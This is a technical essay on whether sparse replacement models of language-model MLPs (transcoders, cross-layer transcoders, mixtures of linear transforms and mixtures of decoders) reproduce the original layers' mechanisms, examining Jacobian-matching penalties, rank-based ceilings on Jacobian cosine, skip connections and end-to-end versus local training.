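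Olah does not investigate the cause, but it may be that ReLU's derivative is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the weights almost never switches it. The gradient of the Jacobian penalty can therefore adjust the weights of features that are active on $p$, but it cannot activate an inactive one. Once an ordinary feature has rotated away from $p$, only reconstruction error can bring it back, and that error may become very small before the feature has rotated all the way back.

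Olah gives no figures for the effect on reconstruction or sparsity. Some loss of sparsity is unavoidable because the faithful solution has two more active features on 5% of inputs, which raises L0 by 0.1. This increase is worth accepting here because the lower L0 came from a mechanism that does not exist in the network.

### Derivative matching before transcoders

Researchers had matched derivatives for years before this, mostly to train better networks from less data. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes training networks on both the values and the derivatives of a target function. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. On seven standard functions from optimisation research, the method reduced test error on six, often by orders of magnitude. It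 did worse than ordinary training only on Ackley's function, which is so bumpy that the slopes at a few points are misleading. The researchers also compressed agents that play Atari games into smaller networks, which matched the original agents' choices better when training included derivatives.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed what this kind of training amounts to. Let $T$ be the original network (the teacher), $S$ the network that imitates it (the student), $z$ a vector of standard random noise and $\sigma$ a small number. Then

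$$\mathbb{E}\,\|T(x+\sigma z) - S(x+\sigma z)\|^2 \approx \|T(x)-S(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_T(x) - J_S(x)\|_F^2.$$

So matching outputs and derivatives at one input is nearly the same as matching outputs alone at many slightly altered copies of that input. The penalty is therefore a demanding test of behaviour on inputs that the training text does not contain, but a less direct check on mechanism than Olah's argument from weights might suggest. For a single ReLU layer, this test comes close to testing the mechanism, because each neuron bends the function at its own threshold and a replacement that matched the function everywhere would have to bend it in the same places. This does not hold for several layers, because different sequences of steps can compute the same function.

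Srinivas and Fleuret trained a 4-layer student network to imitate a 9-layer teacher on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The table shows the student's test accuracy after training on the correct labels and the teacher's outputs, with and without the teacher's derivatives.

| Training images per class | Without derivatives | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.13% | 13.78% |
| 10 | 33.92% | 39.55% |
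| 100 | 50.92% | 52.43% |
| 500 (all) | 56.65% | 54.57% |

Matching derivatives helped the student when images were scarce and hurt it when it had the full dataset. Transcoders are closer to the full-data case because text is plentiful, so the penalty will probably not improve their reconstruction and may make it worse. It could still make them more faithful, but the CIFAR-100 experiment did not measure faithfulness.

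Srinivas and Fleuret also had trouble making the penalty work at depth. In one set of experiments, the optimiser could not reduce the derivative loss at all. When they matched derivatives at intermediate layers, the loss fell by 26% at the shallowest pair of layers but by only 1% at the deepest. They suspect that the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers. A transcoder should largely avoid this problem because it has only one nonlinearity, but a penalty covering several layers at once might not.

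### Right derivatives from the wrong features

Matching derivatives on the training data does not guarantee a match anywhere else. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of values and derivatives at those inputs, some ReLU network has those values and derivatives. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training can reach such a fit, at least for derivatives in chosen directions, if a two-layer network is wide enough and the inputs are far enough apart.

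A real transcoder has far too few features to do this for every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for instance, trained one with about 262,000 features on 400 million tokens. But a transcoder could still do it for the few inputs that recur most often, which are the ones that produce datapoint features.

Olah warns about barely active features with large weights, which are analogous to gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a network's gradients not being useful for finding adversarial examples, the inputs that fool it. The network looks robust because an attacker who follows the gradients won't find these inputs.

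In the absolute-value example, a transcoder can mask the datapoint feature's false derivatives with three more features. With $\lambda = 1$, the datapoint feature wrongly raises the second and third outputs when $x_1$ increases. We can add a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.99)$ and subtracts the result from those two outputs, and add matching features for $x_2$ and $x_3$. On $p$, each added feature has an activation of only 0.01, so together they change each output by 0.02. Yet they cancel all the false derivatives, making the Jacobian exactly the identity. On other inputs they are almost never active.

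To discourage this, Olah suggests also penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. For an active feature, that size is the length of its encoder direction times the length of its decoder direction, however weakly the feature activates. The table shows each penalty at $p$ for the three solutions.

| Solution at $p$ | Active features | Activations weighted by decoder length | Squared Jacobian difference | Further penalty |
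|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary features | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Datapoint feature alone | 1 | 1.73 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Datapoint feature and three masking features | 4 | 1.77 | 0 | 7.24 |

If sparsity means a small sum of activations, the masked solution scores better than the faithful one, and the Jacobian term does not penalize it. If sparsity means few active features, the masked solution is the least sparse of the three. Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps significantly, but it would not be enough in this example unless the tanh were very steep. With $c = 4$, the value that Shabalin and Piotrowski used in their JumpReLU training, the tanh penalty is 3.00 for the faithful solution and 1.17 for the masked one. The further penalty favours the faithful solution, but only in combination with Jacobian matching, since by itself it rates the plain datapoint feature as favourably as the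 ordinary features. Olah has not tested this further penalty, and it might also weaken features that should respond steeply.

Another defence against masking features would be to make larger changes to the input. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) estimates the size of a Jacobian without computing any derivatives, by adding small noise to the input and measuring how far the output moves. Similarly, one could give a transcoder and the MLP the same noisy input and compare their responses. Large enough noise would reveal the masking features. For example, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 should change the output from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1), but the masked transcoder outputs (0.88, 0.89, 0.89) because one of its masking features has switched off and the datapoint feature is pulling all three outputs down. Noise of this size would also switch some inactive features on, so the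 training signal could reach them. Nobody appears to have trained a transcoder this way to improve its faithfulness.

### How close should the match be?

In Olah's example of the small traces that superposition leaves in the Jacobian, the original network spreads one feature over ten neurons. When that feature is active, one would expect the Jacobian to have one large singular value from the feature and nine small ones from the other things those neurons do. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of its independent directions.

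Squaring the entries reduces the pressure to copy the small ones. If the feature has a singular value of 1 and nine others are 0.1 each, ignoring all nine adds 0.09 to the penalty, while missing the feature adds 1. If the nine are 0.3 each, ignoring them adds 0.81, so the pressure to copy them becomes considerable. Nobody has published the size of these small singular values for a real MLP together with an account of which ones matter. Without that, we cannot tell how much of a remaining mismatch is harmless and how much indicates a wrong mechanism.

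Choosing the random vectors differently might help. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, which penalises the Jacobian for a different purpose, uses random vectors orthogonal to the input to exclude the input direction from the penalty. For a transcoder, the vectors could instead follow directions that features in earlier layers write to. The penalty would then concentrate on changes that the network itself makes, and might exclude much of the tail. This is also untested, and the penalty would depend on having good features in the earlier layers.

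### Could it detect a skipped step?

Olah's argument covers a single layer, so the penalty may not bear on skipped computation. The Boolean network suggests that whether it does depends on which derivatives one compares. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the second layer computes the answer $i$ from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the derivative of $i$ with respect to each of them is 1. In a CLT that skips the step, no second-layer feature is active, so the CLT's prediction for that layer does not respond to the layer's input. The CLT's four derivatives are all 0, and their squared differences from the network's derivatives sum to 4. A layer-by-layer penalty would therefore detect the missing step.

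Matching only the derivatives of the network's answer with respect to its input would not force the same mechanism. In the original, the derivatives of $i$ with respect to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 1, −1, 1 and −1. A shortcut feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ and writes the result to $i$ has the same derivatives. Both mechanisms give the same answer, and small changes in the input affect it in the same way, but the original takes two steps and the shortcut takes one.

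The remaining option, the layer-by-layer version, has a drawback for CLTs. Suppose one early feature stands for "Copenhagen" and writes it to seven layers. In the original network, the later MLPs renew "Copenhagen" in response to their own inputs, but the CLT has no features at those layers that do this. The penalty would count this legitimate sharing as an error, as it does a shortcut, and would push the CLT to learn a separate feature at every layer. The result would be close to a PLT, with the long chains that CLTs were meant to remove.

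The same penalty looks more promising for PLTs. If the second layer of a PLT for the Boolean network read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ instead of the intermediate results, its derivatives on the input above would be off by 1 for all eight values, giving a squared difference of 8. The penalty should also expose a late "Austin" feature that reads "Dallas" instead of "Texas", because a random push moves the two concepts independently. Catching these errors may be a better reason to try Jacobian matching than datapoint features are. The absolute-value experiment could not test this because it had only one layer.

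### No language-model result yet

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to train a language model's transcoder with this penalty. In the acknowledgements, Olah mentions colleagues who were working on the more ambitious question of how these ideas relate to real models.

Researchers have so far used the Jacobian mainly for measurement. In an 18-layer language model, Lindsey and colleagues found that larger transcoders seemed to match the original layer's Jacobian less closely. If this holds more widely, larger transcoders alone will not make the derivatives match, which strengthens the case for training explicitly for that match.

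In the most closely related training method, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train sparse autoencoders on the input and output of a model component so that the Jacobian connecting the two sets of features is sparse, with each output feature depending on few input features. Their results show that training with a Jacobian-based loss is workable in a language model. But their loss makes a Jacobian sparse instead of making a replacement's Jacobian match the original, so the results are not evidence about whether matching removes unfaithful features.

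Olah's toy model also lacks two complications of current models and transcoders. The first is that many language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. The derivative of such a neuron is $\sigma(g)$ times the weights for $u$, plus $\sigma'(g)\,u$ times the weights for $g$. The direction it responds to therefore changes from token to token, while a transcoder feature has one fixed encoder direction. The second is that some transcoders use JumpReLU. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5 jumps from 0 to 0.5 when a small change in the input takes it over the threshold, and the Jacobian on either side does not reflect the jump. A transcoder could therefore match every derivative on its training data and still have its jumps in the wrong places.

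## Can a sparse replacement match the derivatives at all?

A transcoder's architecture limits how closely it can be trained to match the original layer's derivatives, and sparsity makes that limit severe. With 64 active features, a transcoder can respond to changes in its input in at most 64 independent directions, while the MLP it imitates may respond in thousands. Several newer designs lift this limit by putting more computation inside each unit, or outside the units altogether, but this makes the result harder to interpret.

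### The ceiling

Each active feature adds one outer product, $d_i e_i^\top$, to the transcoder's Jacobian. That feature can move the output only along its decoder direction $d_i$, no matter how the input changes. With $r$ active features, every resulting change in the output is a combination of $r$ directions, so the Jacobian has rank at most $r$.

This puts a ceiling on the Jacobian cosine. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of the original Jacobian $J$, and let $\tau_1 \ge \dots \ge \tau_r$ be those of any matrix $A$ of rank at most $r$. A standard result, von Neumann's trace inequality, followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

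$$\langle J, A\rangle \;\le\; \sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i\tau_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i^2}\;\,\|A\|.$$

Dividing by $\|J\|\,\|A\|$ turns the left-hand side into the cosine:

$$\cos(J, A) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that comes from the $r$ largest. A matrix that keeps those $r$ singular values and sets the rest to zero reaches this ceiling. For example, if the singular values are 4, 2, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 25, and a transcoder with one active feature can score at most √(16/25), or 0.8.

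The ceiling is much lower when the singular values are all equal. With 64 active features in a layer of width 2,560, the score is then at most √(64/2,560), or 0.16. Reaching 0.9 would take 2,074 active features, too many to call the replacement sparse.

The datapoint feature for the input (1, 1, 1) had a Jacobian cosine of 0.58, or √(1/3), which is the most that any single feature can score against a 3×3 identity matrix. A feature that correctly copied the first number and ignored the other two would also score 0.58. At a fixed number of active features, a low cosine may therefore reflect sparsity more than a false mechanism. The limit also prevents a Jacobian-matching loss from reaching zero, and activating more features may be the easiest way for training to lower it.

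### What real layers allow

The Jacobians of real MLPs have singular values that are far from equal, probably because only a few neurons respond strongly to any one token. Shabalin and Piotrowski directly measured how closely a transcoder could match an MLP's derivatives at best. For each token, they computed the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian and kept as many as the transcoder had active features.

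The transcoder they studied is about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, which has a width of 2,560, and has 47 active features on average. If the spectrum were flat, the transcoder could score at most about 0.14, but it scores about 0.3. The spectrum must therefore be uneven, with the 47 largest singular values holding at least 9% of the squared total, compared with 1.8% in a flat spectrum.

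The transcoder still scores well below the maximum its sparsity allows. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own most active neurons gives a cosine 0.1 to 0.2 higher. These neurons have the same maximum, since each one also adds only one outer product, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they get most of the way to it. So the rank limit explains why no replacement this sparse comes close to a cosine of 1, but not why transcoders do worse than neurons.

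A transcoder may be unable to reach the ceiling even in principle, because the calculation picks the best directions separately for each token, while a transcoder has to reuse a fixed dictionary. Still, a cosine of 0.3 is much closer to a ceiling of 0.5 than to one of 0.9, so it would help if researchers reported the ceiling alongside the cosine.

### Adding a linear path

In a skip transcoder, the skip connection's linear map contributes to both the prediction and the Jacobian:

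$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x, \qquad J(x) = W_{skip} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i e_i^\top.$$

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed this design partly to get around the rank limit, since $W_{skip}$ can have full rank. They found a better trade-off between the interpretability of the features and the damage to the language model's predictions than with SAEs. $W_{skip}$ adds few parameters. For Gemma 3 4B, it has about 6.6 million entries, roughly half a percent of the size of a transcoder with 262,000 features.

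The linear path has the same derivatives on every token, so it can match only what the original's Jacobians have in common. In the absolute-value network, they have nothing in common, because each slope is 1 on positive inputs and −1 on negative ones, and these average to zero. In other layers, a linear path can score well without describing any mechanism. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to each of 2,560 numbers, half of which are positive on any given token. A transcoder with 64 active features can score at most √(64/1,280), or 0.22. A skip connection that copies its input scores 0.71 with no features, even though it contains no information about which numbers were positive.

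The Boolean network gives an even more misleading result. Its second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. A skip connection could instead output $(e+f+g+h)/2 - 1/4$, which is 0.75 when both pairs differ, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. This explains two-thirds of the variance without performing the AND. On the four "true" inputs, the skip connection's derivatives are all ½ and the original's are all 1, but the cosine similarity is still 1 because it ignores magnitude. On the other inputs, the original's derivatives are zero, so the cosine is undefined, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's procedure drops such tokens.

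A skip connection also weakens the argument that matching a single ReLU layer everywhere determines its neurons. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ for any number $u$, a skip transcoder can replace a neuron with a linear term and a feature that is active only when the neuron is not. In the Boolean network, the linear term would be $e+f+g+h-1$ and the feature would be active when neither pair differs. That happens on four of the sixteen inputs, the same number that activate the true neuron. The replacement's outputs and derivatives would match the original's on every possible input, but someone reading the graph would conclude that the layer detects two equal pairs. If a neuron is active on most tokens, the sparsity penalty would even favour this reversed version.

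McDougall and colleagues argue for the linear path because, when a network spreads one feature over several layers, part of what an MLP does is pass existing information along, perhaps after rotating it. In their view, modelling that part as a linear map is more faithful and leaves the features to describe what is new. This seems right for cases like the repeated renewal of "Copenhagen", if the layers treat it linearly, but training doesn't check whether they do. If the step from "Texas" to "Austin" were close to linear on the training text, the skip connection could perform it without any feature representing that step.

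An attribution graph can still include such a step as an edge, because the effect of an early feature on a later one through the skip connection is the early feature's activation times a fixed number, $e_{later}^\top W_{skip}\, d_{early}$. The graph would then show that "Texas" promotes "Austin" but not how the layer does this. Paulo and colleagues leave the question of what the skip matrix computes to future work.

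There is some evidence that the linear path mostly captures things that matter little to the network's behaviour. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip connection to their replacement built from pruned neurons, FVU improved but KL divergence did not. But that replacement already had a learned linear correction on its output, so the result may not carry over to transcoders.

McDougall and colleagues released their Gemma 3 transcoders and CLTs both with and without linear skip connections, which in the CLTs run only from a layer's input to the same layer's output. Comparing how the matched pairs respond to larger perturbations would be a cleaner test of whether skip connections improve faithfulness or only raise the cosine. No one appears to have published that comparison.

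### Switching on whole matrices

In a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), the linear map is no longer the same on every token. Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP with a collection of small linear maps, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The number $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ is a gate that determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. $V_t$ compresses the input to $R_t$ numbers and $U_t$ expands them to the full width, so the transform has rank at most $R_t$. Differentiating gives

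$$J(x) = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} U_t\big(\phi_t V_t + \phi'_t\,(V_t x)\,e_t^\top\big),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the gate's value and $\phi'_t$ its slope. The rank can therefore be as high as the sum of the active transforms' ranks. If one transform of rank 512 and four of rank 32 are active in a layer of width 2,560, the Jacobian can have rank 640. With a flat spectrum the ceiling would be 0.5, compared with 0.04 for five transcoder features.

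A rank-1 transform in a MOLT multiplies a gate by one weighted sum of the input and writes the result along one direction, which is nearly what a neuron in a gated MLP does. A MOLT can therefore imitate how such a neuron's derivatives change from token to token, whereas a transcoder feature cannot because its encoder direction is fixed.

Addition illustrates how larger transforms might help. If a network represents the last digit of a number as a point on a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits, then adding 9 rotates the point by 324 degrees, whatever digit it is added to. Ten transforms of rank 2, one for each digit being added, could replace a hundred lookup features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers geometrically, but do not report finding transforms of this kind.

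Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best MOLTs mixed transforms of different ranks, with two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. At a given L0, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders with about 10 million features, which were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders seemed to stop improving at the largest scales, though the researchers caution that poor tuning might explain this.

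Comparing by L0 favors a MOLT here, because one active transform can do far more than one active feature. A transform of rank $R$ has about as many parameters as $R$ transcoder features. In the mixture above, 31 transforms have a total rank of 2,560, so the average transform has about as many parameters as 83 features. Ten active transforms would use as many parameters as about 830 features, and probably more, since the high-rank transforms are active more often.

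The sparsity penalty doesn't correct for this. It multiplies each gate by the Frobenius norm of $U_tV_t$, which for a matrix with $R$ equal singular values grows only as $\sqrt{R}$. Because the total parameter counts were equal, the experiment is good evidence that MOLTs reconstruct MLPs more efficiently, but it doesn't show that they give a simpler account of what happens on each token.

Lindsey and colleagues compared derivatives on a different network, the 18-layer model in which larger transcoders had matched the Jacobian less closely. At the same L0, MOLTs had a substantially higher Jacobian cosine than transcoders, and it was more stable as they grew. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the rank limit. That can explain the gap but not the transcoders' decline, because the limit depends on the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary. The decline may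 occur because larger dictionaries have room for narrower features, whose encoder directions pick out particular inputs and are less related to how the layer responds to change.

A higher cosine does not rule out datapoint features either. Suppose a transform's gate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and the transform copies the first three numbers. On (1, 1, 1) the gate is 1 and the output is correct. The transform's Jacobian there is the identity matrix plus a matrix of ones. Its cosine with the true Jacobian is 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the datapoint feature in a transcoder. Like that feature, the transform detects one repeated input, but the higher cosine makes this harder to notice. Training a MOLT on Olah's absolute-value data would be an easy way to test whether it memorises in practice.

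### Reading a mixture of transforms

The conditions that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as those that activate a transcoder feature. Lindsey and colleagues found one high-rank transform that is active on full stops and another that is active on Spanish text. It is harder to tell what a transform does once it is active. A transcoder feature always writes the same direction, so a researcher can look up which words that direction promotes. A transform has no fixed direction to look up because its output depends on its input.

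To trace a computation, researchers therefore need a second set of units, such as SAE features, for the residual stream before and after the layer. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, its effect on target feature $r$ through transform $t$ is

$$a_s\;\phi_t\;\big(e_r^\top U_t V_t\, d_s\big).$$

Each gate in a MOLT depends on the input, so the strength of the connection between two features still changes from prompt to prompt, as it did with SAEs. A MOLT partly solves this problem because the variation can be attributed to a few labelled transforms instead of thousands of neurons. But the graph still has to include what caused each gate to open, and the SAEs add their own reconstruction errors.

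Lindsey and colleagues first tried listing the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, without reference to any prompt. They could make little sense of the lists, presumably because many strong connections are side effects of superposition that rarely matter in practice. They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, in which they labelled each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed interpretable computations. But many edges ran through transforms that respond to common words like "is" or "Assistant", and some transforms seemed redundant. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which explains little about how the model gets from the country to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as somewhat more unwieldy than those built from transcoders.

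### Full-rank experts from shared weights

A MOLT keeps its transforms small because thousands of full-rank matrices would take too many parameters. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, avoid this cost by sharing parameters between the matrices. Their mixture of decoders (MxD) first computes a dense hidden layer $h$ with as many neurons as the original MLP. A sparse gate then selects $K$ "experts", each of which applies its own decoder matrix to $h$:

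$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D\,h = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot (D h).$$

Here $a_n$ is the gate's value for expert $n$, $D$ is a decoder matrix shared by all experts, and $c_n$ is that expert's vector of scaling factors. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate decoders would have about 51 billion parameters, while the shared version has about 19 million. If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, rescaling the outputs of $D$ doesn't change its rank, so every expert can have the full rank of the original decoder, and the rank limit disappears even when only one expert is active.

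Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders on layers from four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 480 million tokens of web text. With an MxD in place of the original MLP, the language model's loss was lower than with either alternative at every sparsity level they tested. Reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The MxDs beat skip transcoders despite having slightly fewer parameters.

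The MxD paper presents these results as evidence of faithfulness, but it uses the word to mean accurate reconstruction and preserved predictions, and its main experiments do not compare derivatives. The architecture also makes good scores easy to get. If one expert were always active with a gate of 1 and scaling factors of 1, the MxD would be an ordinary MLP as wide as the original. With the original's weights, it would have an FVU of 0, a Jacobian cosine of 1 and an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing about how the original works.

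Trained MxDs move some way in this direction. Oldfield and colleagues found that a shared expert emerges which performs a common base transformation. They compare it to a skip connection and think it frees the other experts to specialise. Early experiments suggest that MxDs perform only slightly worse without it. But removing it would still leave the dense hidden layer, which performs the nonlinear computation and which L0 does not count.

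The experts seem to specialise. Individual experts predicted the topic of news articles and other known concepts about as well as transcoder features did. Oldfield and colleagues also amplified 100 experts one at a time and had two language models rate the resulting text. The trade-off between fluency and a recognisable theme was similar for transcoders. These tests show when an expert is active and roughly what it promotes, but not how it turns an input into an output. An expert's own contribution is to rescale the coordinates of the residual stream, which usually have no clear individual meaning. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more readable roles than MxD experts, but say the comparison needs more work.

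| Replacement | Highest possible Jacobian rank | What L0 leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Number of active features | Nothing |
| Skip transcoder | Full width | A linear map, active on every token |
| MOLT | Sum of the active transforms' ranks | The size of each transform |
| MxD | Full width | A dense hidden layer as wide as the original's |

### Are MLPs really sparse mixtures?

If the original MLP already worked like a sparse mixture of simpler layers, these designs would be closer to its mechanism than a transcoder is. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) found that sparse mixtures of experts can approximate the dense MLPs of pretrained language models well on activations that occur in the network, but that the approximation fails on random Gaussian inputs.

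This helps to explain why MOLTs and MxDs reconstruct so well, but it is also a reason for caution about their faithfulness. The MLP's weights are the same for both kinds of input, so the mixture structure must depend partly on which inputs the layer receives. Gaussian noise is an extreme case, and a replacement can be useful without handling it. But replacing "Texas" with "California" halfway through a computation also gives later layers an unusual input, and a mixture that fits only the usual ones might respond wrongly. Testing MOLTs with interventions of that size matters more than raising their Jacobian cosine further, and no one appears to have published such a test as of early December 2026.

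Another response is to build the sparse mixture into the language model from the start. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (2026) replaces a transformer's MLPs with a large pool of linear neurons, and a gate selects a tiny fraction of them for each token. The neurons have no nonlinearity, which apparently improves both compute efficiency and interpretability. In a small case study described on the project's page, the active neurons formed clusters related in meaning and played a causal role in recalling facts, and studying them required no replacement model. Each active neuron adds one outer product to the layer's Jacobian, so the original Jacobian is as low in rank as that of a sparse description, and the ceiling is no longer an obstacle. However, this works only for models trained with the new layers, so it cannot help explain existing models.

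## Does matching the network's intermediate activations force the same steps?

The main reason to think that matching activations might force the same steps is Olah's analogy with two sorting programs, which are probably the same if their memory agrees after every operation. Bubble sort, for example, swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3, and most other methods would go through different lists. A replacement model that reproduces the original's activations after every layer should therefore be unlikely to use a different mechanism.

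But another program could look up 3, 1, 2 in a table, find the two lists that bubble sort would produce, and write them to memory in turn. Its memory would match bubble sort's after every operation, even though it never compares two numbers. The difference appears only if someone changes the memory partway through the sort. If the 2 became a 0 after the first swap, bubble sort would continue from 1, 3, 0 to 1, 0, 3, while the lookup program would still write 1, 2, 3.

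A CLT can skip steps in the same way. In the Boolean network, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer output did not depend on its first-layer output.

### Equal values, different causes

Let $s^\ell$ be the original's residual stream after layer $\ell$, for all tokens together. In the original, each stream depends only on the one before it, so $s^\ell = F_\ell(s^{\ell-1})$. A CLT can compute its version from every earlier stream:

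$$\hat{s}^\ell = G_\ell(s^0, s^1, \dots, s^{\ell-1}).$$

Matching activations requires $\hat{s}^\ell = s^\ell$ on the training text. The input $s^0$ determines every later stream, so some function of $s^0$ alone always meets this requirement. A CLT may have too few features to learn that function, but the loss does not favour $F_\ell$ over it.

A PLT is closer to the sorting analogy because its features read only the current stream. But the stream still contains "Dallas" after an MLP has added "Texas", as if the sorting program kept a copy of the unsorted list. A late "Austin" feature can therefore read "Dallas" instead of "Texas".

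Comparing activations at more points, such as after every attention sublayer, would not solve this problem, because the input determines those values too. The same holds for the activations of individual neurons, which other proposed losses use.

Matching activations rules out some errors. If a replacement never represents "Texas", its activations will be wrong after the layer that should have written it. Which other errors a loss rules out depends on which activations the replacement reads during training and what the loss compares.

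### Reading the original's activations or the replacement's own

The standard loss for transcoders is local. Each transcoder takes the original network's activations as input, so none can learn to compensate for another's errors. This loss also takes the least compute for PLTs, because researchers can store the activations and train each layer separately. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used it in *DifFRACT* to train 32 transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1. When they test a feature, they replace only the MLP whose transcoder contains it, which keeps the other transcoders' errors out of the image.

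The errors do matter when all the replacement layers run together, because they compound. One response is to let each transcoder read the replacement's own stream, errors included, and still compare the result with the original's stream:

$$L_{own} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{s}^\ell - s^\ell\|^2.$$

If an early layer passes on only 80% of a signal, a later layer can learn to restore the right value by multiplying the signal by 1.25. But given the original network's activations, the later layer would then make the full-strength signal 25% too large.

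In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found this kind of compensation in the small four-layer model used for Goodfire's weight decomposition. They trained PLTs in three ways, each time on the KL divergence at the output, and then tested them under conditions that differed from training. The table shows how much the PLTs increased the language model's prediction loss from the original 2.71.

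| How the PLTs trained | Same conditions as training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All layers together, reading the replacement's activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, reading the original's activations |
| All layers together, reading the original's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, reading the replacement's activations |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four layers replaced |

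CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned a "compensatory strategy" instead of each MLP's own function. Training on the replacement's activations did reduce compounding, since the loss increased by 0.32, compared with 0.56 to 0.99 for PLTs trained one layer at a time. However, the replacement matched the original's layers poorly.

Reading the original's activations did not prevent this when the layers were trained together, probably because the loss depended only on their combined output. One layer's error could therefore cancel another's. An activation-matching loss such as $L_{own}$ also penalises the error at each layer, so it should leave less room for compensation, but these experiments did not test it.

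Compensation is a particular problem for circuit tracing because researchers studying a single prompt add the replacement's errors back in, so every feature takes the original network's activations as input. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on the replacement's activations were much less accurate under those conditions.

### Matching only the output

End-to-end training minimises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions instead of comparing their activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) developed it for SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They argued that a local loss rewards features for explaining variance, whether or not the network uses that variance. They inserted an SAE at one point in GPT-2 small, passed its output through the network's remaining layers, and trained only the SAE.

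They also saw the risk that the SAE's output might reach the right prediction by a different route, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else. They therefore tested a version that also matches the activations at later layers:

$$L = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{s}^k - s^k\|^2.$$

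Here $\hat{y}$ and $y$ are the predictions with and without the SAE, $z$ is the vector of feature activations, $N$ is the number of layers, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the terms. The sum, called the downstream reconstruction loss, starts after the layer with the SAE, so the SAE can leave out parts of the original vector that no later layer needs.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs with similar effects on the language model's loss.

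| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in language-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

KL training needed fewer than half as many active features, but it produced much larger errors in the activations at every later layer. Some of this error may come from a difference in scale. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, notes that feature activations shrink under pure KL training. But the features also differed greatly between random seeds, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions. With downstream reconstruction, the later activations were about as accurate as with local training, and similar features recurred between seeds. In automated tests, these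 features were at least as interpretable as those from local training.

Bushnaq and colleagues later found a similar instability in transcoders. They matched each feature to its closest counterpart from another seed and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.81 for PLTs trained on local reconstruction and 0.44 for those trained end to end. The corresponding averages for CLTs were 0.61 and 0.35. They do not put much weight on these figures, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

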